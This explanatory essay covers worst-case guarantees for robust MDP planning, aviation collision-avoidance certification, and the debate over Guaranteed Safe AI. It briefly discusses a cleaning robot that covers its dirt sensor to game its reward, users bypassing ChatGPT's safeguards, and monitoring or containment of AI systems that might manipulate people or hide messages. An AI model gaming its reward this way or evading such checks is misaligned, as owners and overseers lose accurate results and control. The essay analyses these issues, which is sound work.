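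Simulating the policy gives a good bound for the hill problem with much less effort. The policy from 10,000 samples reached the goal in all 1,000 simulated runs. If its success probability were below 0.993, the chance of this result would be less than 0.1%. The runs therefore support a lower bound of 0.993, at the same confidence as DARSY's bound of 0.770.

However, those runs all began from one starting state, whereas DARSY's certificate gives a bound for every starting cell at once. The abstraction also finds the policy, while the runs only test it. An engineer who cares about a single starting state would do better to find the policy with the abstraction and then certify it with fresh simulations. Both bounds apply to the real car only if the simulator is accurate.

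The pendulum results show that a certificate of zero is a poor guide to how well a policy performs. With 1,000 samples, the policy in the table succeeded in only 10.8% of simulations. A tighter kind of abstraction also gave a certificate of 0.000, but its policy succeeded 99.7% of the time. When every action has a worst-case value near zero, the planner has almost no basis for choosing between them.

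### Tighter abstractions

Intervals discard some of what the planner knows. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely groups of disturbances. From one starting cell, no group is certain to lead to any particular neighbouring cell, so the lower bound on every cell's probability is zero. One of the groups always leads to cell 5 or cell 6, so these two cells together must receive at least a fifth of the probability, but the interval MDP still allows both to have zero probability.

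If only those two cells are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the interval MDP gives a worst-case value of 0, when the true value is at least 0.2. A two-layer interval MDP, which is the tighter abstraction in DARSY, avoids the mistake if it also bounds the combined probability of cells 5 and 6. A set-valued MDP goes further by keeping track of where each group of disturbances can lead. Nature chooses a cell separately for each group, so the worst-case average is

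Σ P(c) × [ lowest V(s′) among the cells that group c can reach ]

where the sum runs over the groups c. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same division of states and disturbances, this bound is never looser than an interval or two-layer bound. It can also be quicker to compute, because the planner only has to search short lists of cells. But their construction needs the distribution of the disturbances and a way of calculating where each group can lead, so it requires more knowledge than DARSY does.

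*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) shows that, for set-valued MDPs, using smaller cells can bring the bounds on the best attainable probability of success as close together as desired after finitely many refinements, provided the system is known and satisfies certain smoothness conditions. Interval MDPs have no such guarantee for general nonlinear systems, and smaller cells can even make their bounds worse.

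One reason is that halving the cell size also halves the size of the boxes around the landing points, so each box still overlaps about as many cells as before. In an interval MDP, nature can combine the slack in all these cells to move probability far across the state space. A set-valued MDP lets it move each group's probability only among the cells that the group can reach, which get closer together as the cells and groups shrink.

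One problem in DARSY's results, taken from the 2026 paper, requires the system to bring a temperature to a target range while avoiding unsafe values. With 100,000 samples, the ordinary interval MDP certifies a bound of 0.000 and the two-layer version certifies 0.738. For most other problems, the improvement is a few percentage points at most. In the hill problem with 10,000 samples, the two-layer version raises the bound from 0.770 to 0.772, and computing the policy takes 1,118 seconds instead of 211.

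### Environments the planner has not seen

All these certificates concern a single environment. A drone that is safe in one wind may not be safe in another, and its makers can't test it in every kind of weather. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) certifies a policy for untested environments, provided that they come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The planner doesn't need to know that distribution or the transition probabilities in any environment.

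Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a number of environments at random, and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Use the training set to find a policy by any method, such as robust planning or reinforcement learning.
3. In each verification environment, record many runs, build an interval MDP and calculate the policy's worst-case success probability.
4. Take the lowest of these numbers as the guaranteed performance, and calculate how likely a new environment is to fall below it.

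Suppose the policy's success probability is known exactly in each of 300 verification environments. More than a share ε of all environments can be worse than the lowest of the 300 only if all 300 draws missed the worst share ε, which happens with probability (1 − ε)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 1% gives ε = 1.5%, so with 99% confidence, at most 1.5% of new environments would be worse than the worst one tested.

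In practice the 300 numbers are only lower bounds, each correct with 99.99% confidence. The chance that at least one is wrong is up to about 3%, which is more than the 1% allowed for the whole guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow for a few wrong bounds, which raises ε to 2.7%.

A policy for a simulated drone that has to avoid obstacles in varying weather was certified to succeed with a probability of at least 0.71. Its true success probability in the worst sampled environment was 0.711, so not knowing the transition probabilities lowered the certified figure only a little. The policy fell short of 0.71 in only 0.3% of 1,000 new environments. Ignoring the worst few verification environments allows a higher performance to be certified, but raises the risk that the policy falls short of it in a new environment. When the worst ten were ignored, the bound on this risk rose to 7.5%,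 and the policy fell short in 5.7% of the environments tested.

A tight bound doesn't mean that a policy is safe enough to use. In one test problem, a 303-state model of aircraft collision avoidance, the certified success probability was 0.59, very close to the true worst case of 0.595, but a system that could fail about 40% of the time is too dangerous to use on an aircraft.

The method also needs many independent environments. The experiment used 600, with up to a million runs in each. For a real drone, a new environment might mean a new day of weather, but days in the same week have similar weather, so they would not count as independent. Reducing the 1.5% to one in a million would take about 4.6 million verification environments, even if the policy's performance in each were known exactly.

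### How ACAS X chooses an action

Aviation regulators have already approved a safety system whose decisions come from an MDP. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the history of this system, ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and gives them instructions for avoiding it. It succeeds TCAS, which regulators made compulsory for large aircraft after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

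TCAS follows rules written by experts. It assumes that both aircraft will keep their current velocity, and if they are about to come too close, it calculates whether climbing or descending would separate them more. In simulations, it reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots obey. However, it gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and a small change to one of its rules can have effects elsewhere that are hard to predict.

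ACAS X replaces most of these rules with a table. In the version that tells pilots to climb or descend, the state consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are horizontally too close. In the transition model, the other aircraft accelerates at random, following a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, and the pilot responds after a random delay. The penalty is very high for a collision and lower for alerting the pilot and for strengthening or reversing the advice.

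The designers solved this MDP by working backwards from the moment of collision and stored the expected cost of every action in every state. In flight, the sensors don't show the exact state, so ACAS X averages each action's stored costs over the possible states and picks the action with the lowest average. Under the model, neither climbing nor descending would prevent a collision in some states, and for those states the table gives no advisory.

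ACAS X plans on a nominal transition model, though it uses a worst-case rule when several other aircraft are nearby. It scores each action by its result for the aircraft where it does worst, then picks the action with the best score. This takes the worst case over aircraft, but the transition model stays the same.

A robust table would probably alert pilots more often. Suppose a collision is as bad as 5,000 unnecessary alerts, and an alert would certainly prevent it. If the best estimate of the collision probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm from staying silent equals half an unnecessary alert, so the system stays silent. If the uncertainty set allows probabilities up to 3 in 10,000, the worst-case expected harm equals one and a half unnecessary alerts, so a robust system alerts the pilot. Extra alerts can reduce safety, because pilots who get too many may stop trusting them.

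### Testing a table that came from a model

The table may be good only if the model is right. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and Radecki examined this problem in *Robustness of Optimized Collision Avoidance Logic to Modeling Errors* (2010), before ACAS X was fully developed. Such a study tests a finished policy against the errors the researchers choose to simulate, rather than planning for those errors from the start.

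The designers of ACAS X tested the table on different models from the one used to produce it. These were statistical models of how aircraft behave near each other, based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They reproduce relationships that the simple Gaussian model leaves out, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes, and the designers could use them to generate any number of simulated encounters.

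The main measure of safety was how often two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Dividing this rate by the rate without any avoidance system gives the risk ratio, which allows a direct comparison with TCAS. Since near-collisions are rare, the designers can make dangerous encounters more common in the simulation and correct the result for this. They can also use reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail.

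The designers spent 15 months tuning the logic, alternating between simulations and revisions. They also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, mainly to check the simulations and find problems. These flights alone would have been weak evidence of safety, because even 279 independent successes would have ruled out only failure rates above about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. A nine-month trial across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft needed further changes.

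A critic could object that this process examines the table but never certifies the transition model behind it. Manufacturers have to show that their equipment complies with the published ACAS X standard, which includes the logic as computer code, but not that other aircraft really accelerate according to a Gaussian distribution.

I think the designers have a good answer to this. A table can work well even if the model that produced it was crude, so it makes sense to judge the table by its performance. But the answer relies on the radar-based models being accurate and on their errors differing from the original model's. For new kinds of aircraft, there may be too little data to build such a model, and the designers then have to rely on expert judgement.

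Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues checked the logic of ACAS X without using probabilities. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), they proved conditions under which advice is safe for every motion their model allows. In some cases, the version they examined gave advice that did not meet those conditions.

The table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate it. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues studied 45 such networks from a prototype for unmanned aircraft. They proved that most of the networks would never report the way clear when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within a certain range of positions and speeds. They also found inputs for which some networks' advice broke other rules. A proof that a network follows a rule covers every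 input in the range, which testing can't do, but it doesn't bound the probability of a collision.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Before a collision avoidance system can be approved, committees at RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe agree on a standard for its performance and tests. Their members include regulators, manufacturers and pilots' unions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then issues an order with instructions for building equipment to the standard. A manufacturer also needs approval to install the equipment on each type of aircraft. After that, regulators and research organisations keep monitoring the system, which broadcasts a report whenever it issues an instruction to manoeuvre.

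As Katz and colleagues describe it, this process doesn't require a worst-case bound over a set of transition models, and the approval of ACAS X did not rely on one. The certificates from DARSY and the related methods are all for simulated test problems. Some approved products may rely on a robust MDP, but none of this work identifies one.

Regulators have begun to write separate guidance for machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the system's operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and assess how well the system generalises beyond its training data. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes systems that stop learning before they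 enter service from those that keep learning in use. SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324.

A worst-case certificate could help answer the European agency's question about generalisation. Schnitzer and colleagues' guarantee for new environments comes closest to what the agency asks, but the developer would still have to show that the sampled environments represent the conditions in which the system will operate.

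A collision avoidance system does not need a failure probability as low as the overall collision rate, because it is only the last of several layers of protection. Jet transport aircraft now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, while the best certificates from DARSY still allow about one failure in a thousand runs. To certify a failure probability of one in a billion for the hill problem, DARSY would need about 2.6 trillion samples for each cell and action. But TCAS at its best reduces the risk of collision by a factor of 62, which still leaves about 1.6% of the collisions that would otherwise have happened. A certificate of 0.984 for those encounters would therefore match TCAS, and DARSY already exceeds 0.984 on several test problems.

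The assumptions behind a worst-case bound are harder to meet when the transition model includes pilots' reactions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. A small difference in timing can decide whether a pilot hears the controller or the warning first, and so whether the aircraft climbs or descends. No useful Lipschitz constant describes a jump like that. An engineer would have to model the two reactions separately and persuade the regulator that the uncertainty set covers how often pilots choose each one.

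## What a worst-case guarantee cannot promise

Even when a regulator accepts the uncertainty set, the guarantee holds only if the states describe the system properly, the true model is in the set and the rewards measure what the owner wants. Under these conditions, a robust policy earns at least its worst-case return on average, but a single run can still end badly, and the bound can be too low to guide a choice.

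### A true model outside the set

Suppose the safe-or-risky choice has no safe action. The risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and p is assumed to be between 0.5 and 0.9, so the worst-case expected return is 5. If p is really 0.3, the expected return is 3, which is 2 below the guarantee. This shortfall is the reward of 10 multiplied by the 0.2 gap between the true p and the interval's lower end.

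Over many steps such errors add up, and the robust Bellman equation shows how fast. Let V(s) be the robust policy's worst-case return from state s under an sa-rectangular set, and V₀(s) its return under the true model P₀. Let P be the model in the set that lies closest to P₀. V uses the least favourable distribution in the set, so putting P in its place can only raise the right-hand side:

V(s) ≤ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

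Subtracting the ordinary Bellman equation for V₀, and then reasoning as in the simulation lemma, gives

D ≤ γdW / (2(1−γ))

Here D is the largest shortfall in any state, d is the largest L1 distance between P and P₀ for the actions the policy takes, and W is the gap between the highest and lowest values of V.

Suppose the set allows breakdown probabilities of up to 0.1% per step for the machine that earns 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the guaranteed return is 91.0.

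| True breakdown probability | Actual return | Shortfall | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 83.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.5% | 66.9 | 24.1 | 36.0 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 40.7 | 81.1 |

The guarantee weakens gradually, so a set that narrowly excludes the true model is still useful, but here an error of less than one percentage point leaves the plan 45% below the guaranteed value. Widening the set to allow for a 1% breakdown probability makes the guarantee hold in every row of the table, but lowers it to 50.3 even for an owner whose machine hardly ever breaks.

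### A missing variable

The Markov assumption fails if the states leave out information about the past that would help predict the next state. No transition model over those states is then correct, so no uncertainty set of such models can contain a correct one.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step at normal speed and 2 at high speed. A fast step heats it, a normal step cools it, and a second fast step in a row destroys it. The records include whether the machine was working but not whether it was hot. Past operators knew about the heat and always followed a fast step with a normal one, so the records contain 10,000 fast steps and no breakdowns. From these records, the planner calculates with 95% confidence that the probability of a breakdown is at most 0.03% per fast step. The robust planner therefore runs the machine fast at every step, with a guaranteed discounted return of 194 at γ = 0.99,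 but the machine breaks on the second step and the actual return is 3.98.

More records of the same kind would only raise the guarantee towards 200. A statistical check would not detect an effect of earlier steps, because nobody took two fast steps in a row.

If the engineer adds temperature to the state, the data visibly lack any records of a hot machine running fast, so the uncertainty set for that case has to include a breakdown probability of 1. The planner then alternates between the two speeds, with a guaranteed return of 146 and a true return of 150. But someone has to know that temperature matters, and each added variable multiplies the number of states and leaves less data for each.

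A planner can also guard against a hidden variable without modeling it. The robust Bellman bound holds if each set P(s,a) contains every distribution that the hidden variable can produce for that state and action. The equation takes a new minimum at every step, so it doesn't matter why the probabilities change. For the machine, the set for high speed would have to include a distribution under which the machine is certain to break down. The planner would then always use normal speed and guarantee 97, about 50 less than it could guarantee by measuring the temperature.

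### The wrong reward

A cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 whenever its dirt sensor gives a clean reading. If the robot cleans the floor, the chance of a clean reading is between 0.6 and 0.9, with a best estimate of 0.75. If it pulls a loose flap over the sensor, the chance is exactly 0.7. A planner using the best estimate cleans the floor, because 0.75 exceeds 0.7. A worst-case planner covers the sensor, because cleaning might give only 0.6. Its guarantee is valid, but it covers only the reward for clean readings, which the robot can earn while leaving the floor dirty.

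Caution about transitions can make a bad reward more harmful, because the worst-case rule favours predictable actions. Tampering with a sensor may well be more predictable than changing what the sensor measures.

A designer can treat the reward as uncertain too, a case Grand-Clément also covers. If the candidate rewards are "the sensor reads clean" and "the floor is clean", covering the sensor has a worst-case value of 0, so the robot cleans. But the designer still has to think of the right reward and include it, which is the membership problem again. Adding more candidates doesn't solve that problem, because with enough conflicting rewards, every action scores badly on at least one. And if the state records only the sensor reading, no reward over those states can express that the floor should be clean.

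### Averages and disasters

Suppose a company makes 1,000 drone deliveries. The fast route earns 1 per flight, but the drone has up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of crashing, which would cost 1,000. The slow route earns 0.4 and is safe. In the worst case the fast route earns an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per flight, so the robust planner always takes it and guarantees an expected total of at least 500, compared with 400 for the slow route. In that same worst case, the chance of at least one crash in 1,000 flights is 39%.

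The company might raise the stated cost of a crash, but the planner still takes the fast route every time if that cost is below 1,200 and never takes it if the cost is above 1,200. Limiting the probability of a crash instead allows a mix of routes. If the company requires that the chance of any crash stay below 1% under every model in the set, it can take the fast route on 20 flights and the slow one on the other 980. This reduces the guaranteed total by 98, to 402, and cuts the worst-case chance of any crash from 39% to 1%.

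The planner in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2020) minimises the worst-case expected cost while keeping the worst-case expected value of a separate safety cost within a budget. If the safety cost is 1 for the first crash and 0 otherwise, its undiscounted expected value is the probability of a crash. If the safety cost measures damage instead, a budget of 10 permits either a 1% chance of losing 1,000 or a 0.001% chance of losing a million.

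Discounting weakens the limit further. Russel and colleagues discount the safety cost, with γ = 0.99 in their experiment, so an accident 500 steps ahead would count for less than 1% of an immediate one. Their algorithm also treats the budget as a soft constraint, and it simulates both costs under a single model although each may have its own worst case. They tested it on one inventory problem and reported the returns but not how often the policies stayed within the budget, so the experiment is weak evidence that the limit holds in practice. A separate limit is still a sound idea, and the certificates for reaching a goal safely already bound a probability in this way.

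### Bounds too low to use

A planner worried about these limits may keep enlarging the set of possible transition models. Say two actions each return 10 or 0, with estimated success probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B. If each estimate may be off by 0.2, the worst-case expected returns are 5 and 3, and the planner picks A. If each may be off by 0.7, both worst-case expected returns are 0, so the guarantee is almost impossible to violate but gives the planner no basis for choosing between the actions.

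A tie-breaking rule that avoids dominated policies doesn't help if the errors can vary independently, because B is then better under some models. The planner could instead fix the return it needs and calculate how large an error each action can tolerate. If it needs 4, A still succeeds when its estimate is up to 0.3 too high, and B only when its estimate is up to 0.1 too high. So A has the larger margin, and nobody had to choose the size of the set in advance. However, the owner must name a required return, and the margin doesn't measure how likely an error of that size is.

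### Doyle's counterexample

Control engineers have long judged designs by margins of this kind. A controller's gain margin is how far the real strength of the control input can differ from its modelled strength before the system becomes unstable. In the 1970s, engineers knew that a linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and control effort for a linear system, keeps the system stable even if the input falls to half its modelled strength, provided the controller measures the whole state exactly.

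Real controllers usually have only noisy measurements of part of the state. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller estimates the full state from these with a Kalman filter, and it is optimal when the model is correct and the noise is Gaussian. Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) shows that it has no guaranteed stability margins.

His example has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. With u for the control input, w for a random disturbance and v for measurement noise, the system is

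dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

and the controller sees only x₁ + v. Let q be the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and σ the intensity of the disturbance. The optimal controller multiplies its estimates of both variables by f = 2 + √(4+q), and the optimal filter corrects both estimates with a gain of d = 2 + √(4+σ). Now suppose the input is really m times as strong as modelled. Doyle worked out the polynomial that determines stability. The system can be stable only if its last coefficient is positive:

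1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The system is therefore stable only if m is below 1 + 1/(df). For q = σ = 1, an input 5.6% stronger than modelled destabilises it. For q = σ = 10,000, an input 0.01% stronger is enough. Doyle could make the margin as small as he liked by raising q and σ.

The LQG controller is optimal for the noise in its model, but it has no protection against ignorance of m, because the model gives m a single value. By the simulation lemma, a discounted MDP with bounded rewards can't fail so abruptly unless γ is close to 1.

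Doyle concluded that engineers must check the margins of each design and suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. According to 2016 course slides from UC Berkeley, the resulting method, loop transfer recovery, comes from this paper and one he wrote with Gunter Stein in 1979. Adding suitable fictitious noise at the control input can restore the margins of a regulator that measures the whole state. However, the filter is then no longer optimal for the real noise, and the method doesn't suit every system.

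In the 1980s George Zames, Doyle and others designed controllers for a set of systems from the start. The set contains a nominal model plus every error whose size at each frequency stays below a stated limit. The small-gain theorem gives a simple test. If the error can multiply a signal's strength by at most 0.2, and the rest of the loop by at most 4, a signal keeps at most 0.8 of its strength on each trip around the loop, so it dies out whichever error in the set is the real one. Doyle's structured singular value extended the test to several separate errors at once.

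Robust control provided the margin against model error that optimal control lacked, though it usually performed somewhat worse on the nominal model. Engineers still had to specify how large the errors could be and where they could enter, and the proof does not apply if the real error is larger than they specified.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

A dispute over advanced AI systems concerns the same conditions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for the most capable systems, because testers can miss serious failures. They note that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months.

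Dalrymple and colleagues propose an architecture with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the system meets the specification under the world model. The world model may be a set of models, much like an uncertainty set. Because no one can predict people's behaviour accurately, they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against every one.

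"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. Level 0 has no model, level 1 uses a machine-learned black-box simulator, and level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited. At level 5, the specification must hold in every possible world. This is the largest possible uncertainty set, and few useful claims about the physical world would hold across all of it.

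The proposal partly addresses the problem of wrong rewards by requiring a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that there is no pressure to optimize further once it has done so. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that words like "harm" are vague, and that what people specify often differs from what they intend.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model. One answer is that the verifier can account for model uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. The formula is correct, but a strong guarantee over many steps requires a very small ε. With ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37%. To guarantee 99% over a million steps, ε must be about one in 100 million.

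Another, less convincing answer is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. Such a system needs its predictions to hold only along one path, which it can choose and correct as it goes, while a verifier needs bounds that hold along every path. The last answer is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on tests alone, but the assumptions may still be false.

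Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and never to physical systems. Engineers used a formal tool to check software that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, but they proved only that the software had no internal bugs. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk in a Mars mission to software. Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, because that would mean simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

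A commenter on the post called this a straw man, since the proposals don't require such a simulation. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points. But he expected stronger adversaries and AI systems that are much better at mathematics to change what is needed and what is feasible. He later explained that the DNA proposal was for a synthesis machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. Proving that a machine follows a list is far easier than proving that a sequence is harmless, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list.

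Nora Ammann, another co-author, gave the fullest defence in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. For example, a model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be sound without predicting the temperature. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and rejecting every sequence that might. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, as a larger uncertainty set usually means rejecting more useful options. The check is sound only if the list of ways to cause harm is complete, and Dickson had already mentioned another way, the direct insertion of DNA into human cells by gene editing.

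Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted but declined to become a co-author. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that the method only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Replying to Ammann's post, he called the programme "vaporware" and dismissed the idea that sound models of this kind could give useful bounds. He thought monitoring a system in use was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

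A guarantee that depends on a model gives a good reason to monitor whether the model still fits. Suppose a monitor allows a risky action 50 tries and stops it if 18 or fewer succeed. If the action's true success probability is in the assumed range of 0.5 or more, the monitor stops it by mistake at most about 3% of the time. If the probability is 0.3, the monitor stops it 86% of the time. Monitoring may not help when a machine can break permanently, because the breakdown may be the first sign of trouble.

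Ammann proposes using a simpler, trusted controller as a backup. The verifier only checks that, over the next couple of steps, the advanced system stays in states from which the backup can recover. Each check is easier because it covers a short horizon. However, the model must still be accurate about which states are recoverable, and a long run requires many checks.

Ammann also limits the claim to fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and she doesn't expect the method to produce safe chatbots. For AI systems that might manipulate people, she proposes containment. The system would have to prove that its answer is correct and that no other answer is possible. It could then only give that answer or decline, which would leave no room for hidden messages. However, few questions put to an AI system have a single provable answer.

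The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test the approach on physical systems in a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it was changing course because AI had advanced faster than expected. It has since dropped a planned second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann, who has taken over as director, set out the revised plan in a May 2026 thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools. Ammann concedes in the thesis that international agreement on checking AI outputs in this way has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

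Software suits the method better because a program's text largely determines what the program does, so the model can be nearly exact. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof of correctness, which withstood attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that AI agents helped prove several security properties of the messaging protocol in a four-week project. The proofs covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app.

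The thesis also accepts much of Hatfield-Dodds's argument. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is funding tools to help people audit both. She keeps run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence.

ARIA doesn't cite failed physical models as a reason for the change, so the pivot doesn't prove the critics right, though it removes many of the demonstrations that could have refuted them. The certificates for simulated cars and pendulums show that useful worst-case bounds exist for systems with a few state variables. It is not yet known whether they exist for a power grid, which also involves people and markets. The first-round physical projects that ARIA is still funding may provide some evidence.
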